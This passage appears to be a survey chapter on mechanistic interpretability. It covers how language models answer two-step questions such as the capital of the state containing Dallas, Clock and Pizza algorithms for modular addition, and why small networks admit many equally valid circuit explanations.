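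The researchers also ran the sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so if Haiku had only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have made it name California's capital. This is good evidence that Haiku can go from a state to its capital without writing the state down, and that the Texas features normally determine which state's capital it gives.

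In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a stand-in. For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, which matched the groups in Haiku. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six. When they suppressed the Texas group, Llama still named a state capital, but the wrong one. By adjusting a single neuron from the group that favours capitals, they could also change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions, as if the model had stopped after the first step.

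### The direct route from Dallas to Austin

The graph for Haiku also contains direct links from the Dallas features to the Austin features, which bypass Texas and support the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. They found parallel routes of some kind for almost every prompt they studied.

If someone asked Haiku how it knew, it might reply that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. On this evidence the reply would be true, because the model represented Texas and its answer depended on that representation. But the reply would be incomplete, because it would leave out the direct links. These links may only be a memory of the conclusion, like the table of stored answers about Ann and Cal, but they helped produce the answer, so a full account of the procedure would have to include them.

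The omission could matter in practice. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston and engineers corrected the model's stored fact about Texas. The two-step route would give Houston for Dallas, El Paso and every other Texan city, but the direct links would still push the answer towards Austin. Anyone who thought the two-step explanation was complete would expect the correction to fix all these answers, but some might stay wrong.

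The direct link from Dallas to Austin could partly be an artefact of the method, though. Lindsey and colleagues used a stand-in for the model called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute directly to any later layer. They note that this makes links that skip layers much more prominent. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network whose steps were known in advance. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the California swap changed the original model's answer.

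The swap doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes either, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features. Strong enough activation could make the two-step route determine the answer even if the direct links usually contributed a lot. Measuring the direct route would require removing the Texas features without inserting another state's, then checking how much more likely the model still was to answer "Austin" than another capital. In Llama, suppressing the Texas group was enough to stop the model from giving the right answer, so any direct route there was too weak to produce "Austin" without that group.

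### The same question in Gemma

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) tests the Dallas question on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. It reads the model's activations with lenses, which translate the activations at one layer and position into words. The older "logit lens" shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The newer "Jacobian lens" also accounts for what the later layers usually do with such activations.

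With the Jacobian lens, "Texas" was among the five top-ranked words at the position of "Dallas" from layer 6. At the last word of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, "Texas" appeared at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. To test whether the model used the state, Zahedi and colleagues removed the state's component from the activations at the city's name and added four times as much of another state's. Gemma then gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities. Random changes never did this. Swapping the city in the same way worked less often (65%), which suggests that later layers rely on the state more than on the city's name.

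They also tested cities elsewhere in the world, where the bridge is a country. In 77% of cases, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country did, as one would expect if the model had memorised a link between the city and the capital. But swapping the country at the city's name changed the answer in 98% of pairs. The order in which words become readable is therefore weak evidence about which route the model takes. It may use both routes, or it may complete the two steps close together.

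Gemma answered only 25 of the 46 American questions and 30 of the 51 others correctly. Its mistakes included "Florida" for Tampa and "Switzerland" for Zurich, as one would expect if it had taken the first step but not the second. A model with only direct links from cities to capitals would be less likely to make this mistake, although misreading the question could also cause it.

### When models skip the middle fact

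Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 kinds of two-step task, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. They showed Llama 3 3B ten examples of each task and then a new input. They analyzed the twelve tasks with enough cases where the model got both the separate steps and the combined question right. For each case, they used the logit lens to find the best rank that the middle item, such as the director, reached at any layer.

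In 82% of cases, the middle item either ranked first or second at some layer or never reached the top ten. When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite nearly always showed up first, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never did. Adding 10 to a number and doubling it also left different traces from adding 100 and doubling it, even though the two tasks have the same structure.

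Khandelwal and Pavlick found that they could largely predict on which tasks a model would skip the middle item. A model represents each word with one list of numbers as input and another as output. For some tasks, roughly the same shift turns every input word's list into the output list for its answer. The better a single shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the middle item, and this fit accounted for 65% of the variation in trace strength between tasks. Accuracy was only weakly related to the strength of the trace ($r^2 = 0.22$), so a correct answer is little evidence of whether the model computed the middle item.

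Failing to find the director doesn't prove that the model skipped him. In Gemma, the logit lens typically needed 15 more layers than the Jacobian lens to find the state at the city's name, and Khandelwal and Pavlick could have missed some middle items for the same reason. But they got similar results with another way of reading activations, and their interventions supported the split. The prompts may also have encouraged shortcuts, since they gave only inputs and outputs without mentioning directors. By contrast, the phrase "the state containing Dallas" nearly spells out the first step.

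Another approach is to choose questions for which a shortcut is unlikely. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The Dallas question, whose answer is Austin, would be a poor choice by this standard.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts but couldn't combine two of them without writing out the steps. They could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing anything out. These successes are strong evidence of unwritten two-step reasoning, since no training text could have linked the first item to the answer. The failures show that a model can know two facts and still be unable to combine them without written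 steps.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found a similar failure in models they trained on artificial text. A standard transformer answered almost none of the two-step questions whose middle item had not appeared in any two-step training example. They then built models that run the same layers twice and pass the middle item to the second run as an ordinary input word. Two of the three versions answered such questions almost perfectly when training rewarded only the final answer. When they trained the models to predict every word, as is standard for language models, accuracy rose and then fell because the second step got worse, even though the models could still recall both facts.

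### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

Ordinary models often fail in this way too. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often a model got the combined question wrong when it had got every separate step right. On four of their tasks, this happened 72% of the time for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). The rate was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which can reason in writing before it answers (OpenAI has since replaced both models). o4-mini may have had other advantages, but writing should help because the middle item then becomes part of the input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models retrieved the right middle item but often didn't use it in their later layers.

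*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions. The models answered correctly 119 out of 120 times when asked each step separately, but only 35 out of 60 times when asked the combined question. Typical mistakes again gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Yavuz could also cause this mistake. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a question about the film's main character into the two-step question, and the models then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". This worked for 28 of the 32 questions tested across the three models, while copying 12 random neurons never worked. Part of the effect was probably damage to the right answer, because copying activations from an unrelated two-step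 question also weakened that answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the preference alone. "The model went through Simba" may therefore correctly describe the steps even when no single set of neurons is "the Simba step".

The order is less clear when a question takes more than two steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that chain up to four facts. For two-step questions, the middle item became readable before the answer, as a step-by-step account predicts. For four-step questions in Llama, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle item at layer 5.6. They read the answer at the last word and the middle item at the subject's name. They propose that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once and the later layers select among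 them. The early answer could also be a rough estimate that later layers confirm or replace. In both cases, a written list of four steps could name the right facts in an order the model didn't follow.

### Readable results that the model may not use

In Gemma's later layers, the state was readable at the last word as well as at the city's name. But swapping the state at the last word produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of pairs, compared with 92% at the city's name. On the Dallas question, the swap at the last word made Gemma output "California".

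In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-7B with cities, countries and capitals. Replacing the part of the activations that held the country changed the answer in 79% of pairs when done at the city's name, but in none when done at the last word. Yet the country could be read at the last word with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onwards.

Merin's main example is arithmetic. Suppose Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. Someone working through this finds 30 + 30 = 60 and then 60 − 13 = 47. Merin gave problems of this form, $a+b-c$, to Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs the same layers up to four times, and had it answer without writing any steps. To see whether the model's activations contained the unwritten sum $a+b$, Merin examined them after the first digit of the answer, just before the model produced the last digit.

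Finding the sum there isn't straightforward, because the activations also contain traces of the question, and a probe might read off 30 and 30 and do the addition itself. Every word or number that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the question, including the colour of some benches in an irrelevant sentence. Merin therefore removed whatever copies of the three numbers and the answer's last digit could explain, then examined the rest. In a second version of each problem, the friend takes stickers away, so the middle result is $a-b$. When the problem required a sum, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variation and the difference 0.4%. When it required a difference, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. In both cases, the required result was slightly easier to read.

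This still doesn't show that Ouro added first and subtracted second. If $d$ is the last digit of the answer, then

$$d \equiv a+b-c \pmod{10}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a+b \equiv d+c \pmod{10}.$$

For Maya, $d$ is 7 and $c$ ends in 3, and 7 + 3 gives the 0 at the end of 60. If the network had reached 47 in some other way, and its activations contained both the answer and some information about the 13, a probe could read the last digit of 60 just as well. No probe can distinguish these two cases, because the two quantities are always equal.

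If Ouro gets the last digit from the sum, replacing the sum's 0 with a 2 should change the final 7 to a 9, since 62 − 13 = 49. To test this, Merin replaced the part of the activations that corresponded to $a+b$ with the same part from another problem, and held it there (a "clamp") at the end of each of the first three passes through the layers. This changed the written digit in about 4% of pairs. Clamping the answer's own part changed it in 91%, and clamping a random part in 0.3%.

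Four per cent is above chance but very low for a step that is supposed to lead to the answer. Under the rule Merin had set in advance, the sum counted as unused. Merin later found that this rule was unreliable in small networks that did use a middle result, and now calls the question unresolved. Two other tests make it less likely that Ouro keeps a running total. In those small networks, a similar clamp changed the answer in 44% to 98% of pairs, even after Merin weakened the signal to about the level in Ouro. In Ouro, replacing all the activations at the end of the sentence that gives the second number, before the model had read the third, did not change the answer. But Ouro could use the sum at a position that Merin didn't test, or store it in a form that the clamp missed.

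If Ouro explained that it had added 30 and 30 and then taken away 13, being able to read 60 from the model would therefore be weak support for the explanation. A report about Dallas that mentions Texas has much better support, because replacing Texas with another state changes the answer in the way the report implies. But the failed clamp doesn't refute the report about Maya's stickers. A probe can also miss something that is present. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary probe identified a digit copied from the question at most 14% of the time, although comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed that it was there.

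The problem also arises when a model does write its steps. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House and told it to think step by step. The Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written "Australia". Across 44 two-fact questions that Gemma answered correctly, the answer was already the top word somewhere in the prompt 43% of the time, while a plausible wrong answer was the top word at most 5% of the time. Gemma may have computed these answers before it wrote the steps that appear to lead to them. But Zahedi and colleagues only read the early answers and didn't change them, so the final answers may still have depended on the written steps.

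## Two ways for a network to add around a clock face

Researchers can trace only part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma add or name capitals, because these models do so much else. A small network trained on one task is easier to study. Researchers often use modular addition, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so 12 counts as 0. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2.

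Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. They trained each network on 80% of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums and kept only networks that got all the others right. These networks give essentially the same answers, so further questions can't tell them apart, whereas a longer series can separate someone who uses a rule from someone who pictures a line. But researchers can inspect every weight, which makes the networks a clean test of whether several procedures can compute the same function.

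### The Clock

Both procedures start by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. On a clock with $p$ hours, the number $a$ goes to the point

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The frequency $k$ is the whole number of times the numbers go round the circle as you count from 0 to $p$. On an ordinary clock, $p$ is 12 and $k$ is 1, so each hour takes up 30°.

The Clock adds the angles. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network has coordinates instead of angles, but it can add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

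$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0), so the result is (0.5, 0.87), which is where 2 is. To score a candidate answer $c$, the network multiplies the coordinates of this point by the matching coordinates of $c$ and adds the products, which gives

$$\text{score}_{\text{Clock}}(c) = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

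The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

Attention can do the multiplication because it multiplies quantities computed from the input by each other. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in a transformer before Zhong and colleagues began their work.

### The Pizza

The Pizza averages the two points. For 8 and 6 the average is (−0.75, −0.43), which points towards 7, halfway between them. The pair 9 and 5 also averages towards 7, while 11 and 3 average towards 1, on the other side of the clock. All these pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and their averages lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest the average. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

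In general, the average is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This has half the angle that the network needs, and if the factor in front is negative, the point lands on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values fix both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. If the network takes the size of the first coordinate minus the size of the second, it gets roughly $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos w(a+b)$. Doing the same with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Comparing the result with each candidate, as before, gives

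$$\text{score}_{\text{Pizza}}(c) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For 8 and 6, the two quantities are 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 and, with the turned axes, 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, and the closest hour is 2, at 60°. A network can easily compute absolute values if its neurons use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, because $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$.

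The Pizza's weakness is the extra factor, which is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but $\cos 90° = 0$ for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 8 and 2. The average of 8 and 2 is the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 9 and 3, although 8 + 2 = 10 and 9 + 3 = 12. In both cases every candidate scores zero, so this circle provides no information about the answer. The Clock can still add 8 and 2, since 240° + 60° = 300°, the position of 10.

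### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one that always attends equally to both numbers and so can't use attention to multiply. They devised two measures:

- Gradient symmetricity is how similarly a candidate's score responds to small changes in the two numbers' points. In the Pizza only the points' sum matters, so the responses are the same. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The measure was 0.99 for the network with uniform attention and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention.
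- Distance irrelevance is how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are the same distance apart, relative to how much it varies overall. It should be low for a Pizza, whose score depends on $a-b$. It was 0.17 with uniform attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

In the network with uniform attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

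The researchers then blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks, which use longer lists of numbers, switched at a higher share, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than attention. With enough width, and after several tries, they even got a Pizza with fully ordinary attention.

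A single Pizza makes many mistakes, so networks run several. The network with uniform attention used three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that are ten apart, such as 0 and 10, are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 3, where the extra factor is only 0.03. On the circle with frequency 17 they are close together, and the factor is 0.93. When the researchers kept only one circle, this network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles.

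The Pizza network also had three spare circles that seem to help it add opposite numbers. On a twelve-hour clock, a spare circle would give each hour 60°, which puts 8 and 2 at the same point, 120°. The network then favours the answer whose ordinary position is opposite that point, at 300°, which is 10, the right answer. For 1 + 1 the same calculation favours 8, so a spare circle can't do the addition by itself. By the end of training, removing the spare circles lowered accuracy only to 99.7%, although they were still easy to see in the network's representations of the numbers.

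Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, found the Pizza in a small network that added on a seventeen-hour clock and represented each number by just two coordinates. When the numbers formed a circle, the sums of pairs lay along lines through the centre, as the Pizza requires. But at most 18 of 100 training runs produced a circle at any setting. Most of the others produced more or less regular grids, on which pairs with the same answer tend to land together. Zhong and colleagues also found circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task. Other networks in their study arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. They did not work out how those networks add, so there are probably more than two procedures.

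### One procedure after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that Clocks and Pizzas carry out the same, more abstract procedure, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The ordinary theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 12 = 3 × 4. The remainders on dividing by 3 and by 4 then together determine the answer. For example, 8 + 6 = 14 leaves 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset. If each hour takes up 120° of a circle, then 2, 5, 8 and 11 all fall on the same point, so the circle can represent that coset.

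The number 59 is prime, so a 59-hour clock has no useful cosets. But on a circle with frequency 17, going up by 7 moves a number only one fifty-ninth of the way round, since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The nearest neighbours of 10 on this circle are therefore 3 and 17. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours like this an approximate coset. If the right answer is 10, the three main circles in the Pizza network above favour these numbers most:

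- frequency 17: 55, 3, **10**, 17, 24
- frequency 3: 29, 49, **10**, 30, 50
- frequency 44: 2, 6, **10**, 14, 18

Only 10 is on all three lists. In practice each circle gives every candidate a score, and the network adds up the scores.

A network needs few frequencies for this. McCracken and colleagues prove that five random frequencies on a 59-hour clock give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Eleven would be enough for a clock with 59,000 hours. Consistent with the theorem, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of hours.

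The main evidence for a shared procedure comes from individual neurons. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of one wave in $a$ and one wave in $b$, both with the same frequency. This held for both kinds of transformer and for networks without attention. Replacing neurons with such waves usually left the accuracy unchanged. On a 66-hour clock, where exact cosets exist, every kind of network tended to use frequencies that produce them.

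This is good evidence that the networks have something important in common, and it makes a stored table of 3,481 answers very unlikely. It is weaker evidence that they follow the same procedure. An approximate coset can be as long as the whole circle, so saying that a neuron responds to one adds little to saying that it follows a wave. The abstract procedure also doesn't specify how a network produces its waves, and McCracken and colleagues accept that Clocks and Pizzas may do this very differently. They place their account at Marr's computational level, which describes what a system computes rather than how, so it is compatible with the claim that Clocks and Pizzas are two procedures.

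### The disc inside the Clock

Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the inputs to its neurons at one frequency. A Clock should give a thin circle, because only the angle of the sum matters. They found a filled disc instead, which is what averaging would give. Hundreds of newly trained networks with ordinary attention showed much the same pattern as those with uniform attention.

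This makes it doubtful that the published network is a pure Clock, but it doesn't show that the network is a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a Clock is impossible if every neuron's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. That assumption excludes multiplication, and they report that it fails for some neurons in networks with ordinary attention, whose inputs also contain a term that depends on $a+b$. When they recalculated gradient symmetricity for their own networks, the two kinds overlapped, but they rate the difference between them as "very strong" in their table. The two published networks also still differ when only one circle is left, because the accuracy of one falls to zero at particular distances between the numbers and the accuracy of the other doesn't depend on distance. The most likely explanation is that networks with ordinary attention mostly add the points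 together and also do some multiplying.

They also suggest that all these networks carry out the same mapping, from a pair of points on two circles to a point on one circle. But that mapping is just the addition of angles, which any network that places $a$, $b$ and their sum on circles has to carry out. It therefore describes the function the networks share without specifying how they compute it.

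He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, blur the line from another direction. They trained a network without attention on a 23-hour clock, then replaced the ReLU in the finished network with other operations. Accuracy stayed perfect with absolute values and with squaring, but fell to about 4% when they simply passed the input through. Squaring matters here because

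$$(u+v)^2 = u^2 + 2uv + v^2,$$

which contains the product $uv$. A network that adds two waves and squares the result has therefore multiplied them, along with producing some unwanted terms. In an idealised version of this network, most of the unwanted terms cancel across neurons, but false peaks remain at double each input. For 8 + 6 the right answer is 14, and 16 and 12 get peaks about half as high. Whether such a network works like a Pizza or like a Clock depends partly on whether squaring a sum counts as multiplying.

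### When two procedures count as one

Computer scientists faced a similar problem long before anyone looked inside these networks. The Euclidean algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others. Given 21 and 6, one version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they match, reducing 21 to 15, 9 and then 3, and finally 6 to 3. Another version divides 21 by 6 and gets the remainder 3 at once. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, point out that most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, although the subtraction version is slower and is the only one a child who can't yet divide could use.

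"When Are Two Algorithms the Same?" argues that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm", because the answer depends on the purpose. Someone who has to run the program cares about speed and memory, whereas someone who uses it in a proof cares about the underlying idea. Small changes may also each seem too trivial to create a new algorithm, yet enough of them can turn one algorithm into another that looks quite different. Gradually changing the blend of two kinds of attention produces such a series. Zhong and colleagues found a sharp switch, but they think some networks lie in between, with Clocks on some circles and Pizzas on others.

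*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, counting every program as its own algorithm and counting all programs that perform the same operation as one algorithm. Neither is much use for judging reports, because almost no report could be specific enough under the first, and "I added them" would be a complete description under the second.

A graded measure of similarity may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two descriptions as equivalent, at a chosen level of detail, if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test their method, they built networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was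 0.43 between different sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. The method compares internal representations, so it doesn't need a description of either procedure. Applying it to many Clocks and Pizzas would show whether they are more like two ways of sorting or like sorting and counting.

The disagreement hasn't ended. The survey of earlier work in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms for one task, and also the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a framework that unifies them. The paper itself extends the Clock to multiplication. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5.

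### What a truthful report would have to say

These networks can only output a number, so any report from them is hypothetical. But we know their procedures well enough to check what different reports would get right. The table includes a network that has memorized every answer.

| Report | Clock | Pizza | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I added the numbers around the clock." | True | True | Debatable |
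| "I scored every answer on several circles and chose the best total." | True | True | False |
| "I multiplied the numbers' coordinates." | True | False | False |
| "I averaged the numbers' positions." | False | True | False |

The second report is correct at the level of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It is far more informative than "I added" because it rules out stored answers and explains how a network can correctly solve sums it never saw in training. That may be enough for a listener who only wants to know whether to trust the network on new sums.

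It would not be enough for someone who planned to shrink the network by removing two of its three circles. If only the circle with frequency 3 remained, a Pizza would have almost no basis for adding 0 and 10, which are nearly opposite on that circle, but a Clock would have no special trouble with them. The listener would learn this only from the last two reports, so for this purpose the Clock and the Pizza have to count as different procedures, whatever they share at a higher level.

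Either of those two reports could also be partly true. In a network that runs a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another, "I averaged the numbers' positions" would describe some of the computation, much as "Dallas is in Texas" describes one of the ways Haiku reaches the answer "Austin". A complete report would have to describe each circle separately. Reports on large models may also have to describe several computations. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a general addition circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that divides into parallel computations, which together determine the answer although each alone leaves it ambiguous. It warns that talking about "the" addition circuit hides this division.

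## Small networks with more than one correct explanation

Checking a report against a network's internals only works if the internals fit only one procedure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations. They called an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if the accepted tests ruled out its rivals. Almost none of their networks had an identifiable explanation.

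The networks compute simple functions of two inputs, A and B, each either on or off. The main example is XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way, since flipping either switch turns the light on or off. The XOR networks have two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output.

### Two ways to look for an explanation

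Some researchers start by searching the network for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that still gives the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Then they work out what each neuron in the circuit computes.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, one algorithm for XOR combines two simpler checks, called gates. OR is on if at least one input is on, and NAND is on unless both are. XOR is on when both gates are on. Another algorithm checks whether only input A is on and whether only input B is on, and outputs "on" if either check succeeds. To test an algorithm, researchers propose a place in the network for each gate, such as a single neuron, and carry out interchange interventions there.

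The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Take two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Run the algorithm on $b$, but give one gate the value it has on $s$. Then run the network on $b$, but copy in the activations that the proposed place has on $s$. The score is the share of pairs for which the two outputs match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\big[\text{algorithm}(b,s) = \text{network}(b,s)\big].$$

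Here $n$ is the number of possible inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs for each gate.

Suppose only A is on in the base and only B is on in the source. OR is on in both, so copying OR should leave the answer on. The check for "only A" is on in the base and off in the source, so copying it should turn the answer off. So no place in the network can get a perfect score both as OR and as "only A".

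### Thousands of explanations for one network

In their first XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fitted its neurons' activity. When they started with algorithms instead, they tried only two, but both got a perfect score, and there were 159 ways in total to place the algorithms' gates in the network.

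One circuit from a second XOR network shows how this can happen. It has neurons P and Q in the first layer and R and S in the second. The cut-off points that Méloux and colleagues list for each neuron imply three levels of activity:

| Inputs on | P | Q | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | high | high | medium | medium | off |
| Exactly one | medium | medium | low | high | on |
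| Both | low | low | high | low | off |

A gate has only two values, so reading the neurons as gates requires deciding whether "medium" counts as on or off. If it counts as on, P is NAND, because P is on unless both inputs are on. If it counts as off, P is NOR, because P is on only when both inputs are off. Q can also be either gate. The circuit needs one NAND and one NOR to compute XOR, but either neuron can be the NAND.

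The second layer is equally ambiguous. If medium counts as on for R, then R is the opposite of the right answer, and the output might reverse it and ignore S. If medium counts as off for S, then S is the right answer, and the output might copy it and ignore R. This circuit has 24 readings in total. The whole network has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings.

These numbers overstate the problem somewhat, because the readings only had to fit the network's normal runs, and an intervention could rule some of them out. If the output just reverses R, copying R's activity from a run with one input on into a run with none should turn the output on. If the output just copies S, the same change to R should leave the output off.

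The second strategy does use interventions, and it was more selective. Only four of 56 formulas for XOR got a perfect score in this network. One combines OR with NAND, and another combines NOR with AND in the same neurons, so the two differ only in which level of activity counts as "on". The other two compute the answer and then add a redundant check against OR or NOR. One could reasonably count the four as two algorithms, or even one, but the location remains ambiguous because either of two neurons can serve as OR.

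When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had only one reading, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect placement of an algorithm's gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

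These results are hard to extrapolate to language models. Language models are far larger, which should make the problem worse. But they also perform many tasks, and the small networks had fewer explanations when they had to learn up to four functions together.

### Any algorithm in any network

Larger networks often spread one step of a computation over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping that recombines the neurons' activity into new quantities. They swap one of these quantities between two runs, then convert the result back into neuron activity.

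Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test can't identify which algorithm a network uses if the mapping can take any form. Under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that performs it. The most important conditions are that every layer keeps all the inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output. The network must also have enough neurons to represent each step of the algorithm in the right order.

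Roughly, this works because a layer whose activity differs for every input contains enough information to compute any intermediate step, even one that the network never computes. A sufficiently flexible mapping can compute that step itself and, after a swap, convert the result into whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the mapping performs.

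Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. In one task, two people find a mango, one gives it away, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names appears again and answers with the other. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm got a perfect score in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

### Limits on the mapping and tests on new inputs

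An obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Many researchers use linear ones, in which each new quantity is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. In the mango task, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings where there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they know of no general way to decide when a mapping is too flexible.

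The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier. They argued that simple accounts of computation make it trivial for a system to carry out a computation, because they put so few limits on how physical states can be mapped to the steps of a program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that whether a system carries out an algorithm depends on which mappings are allowed. They think that choice should depend on what the explanation is for, and especially on whether it helps predict what the system will do in new cases.

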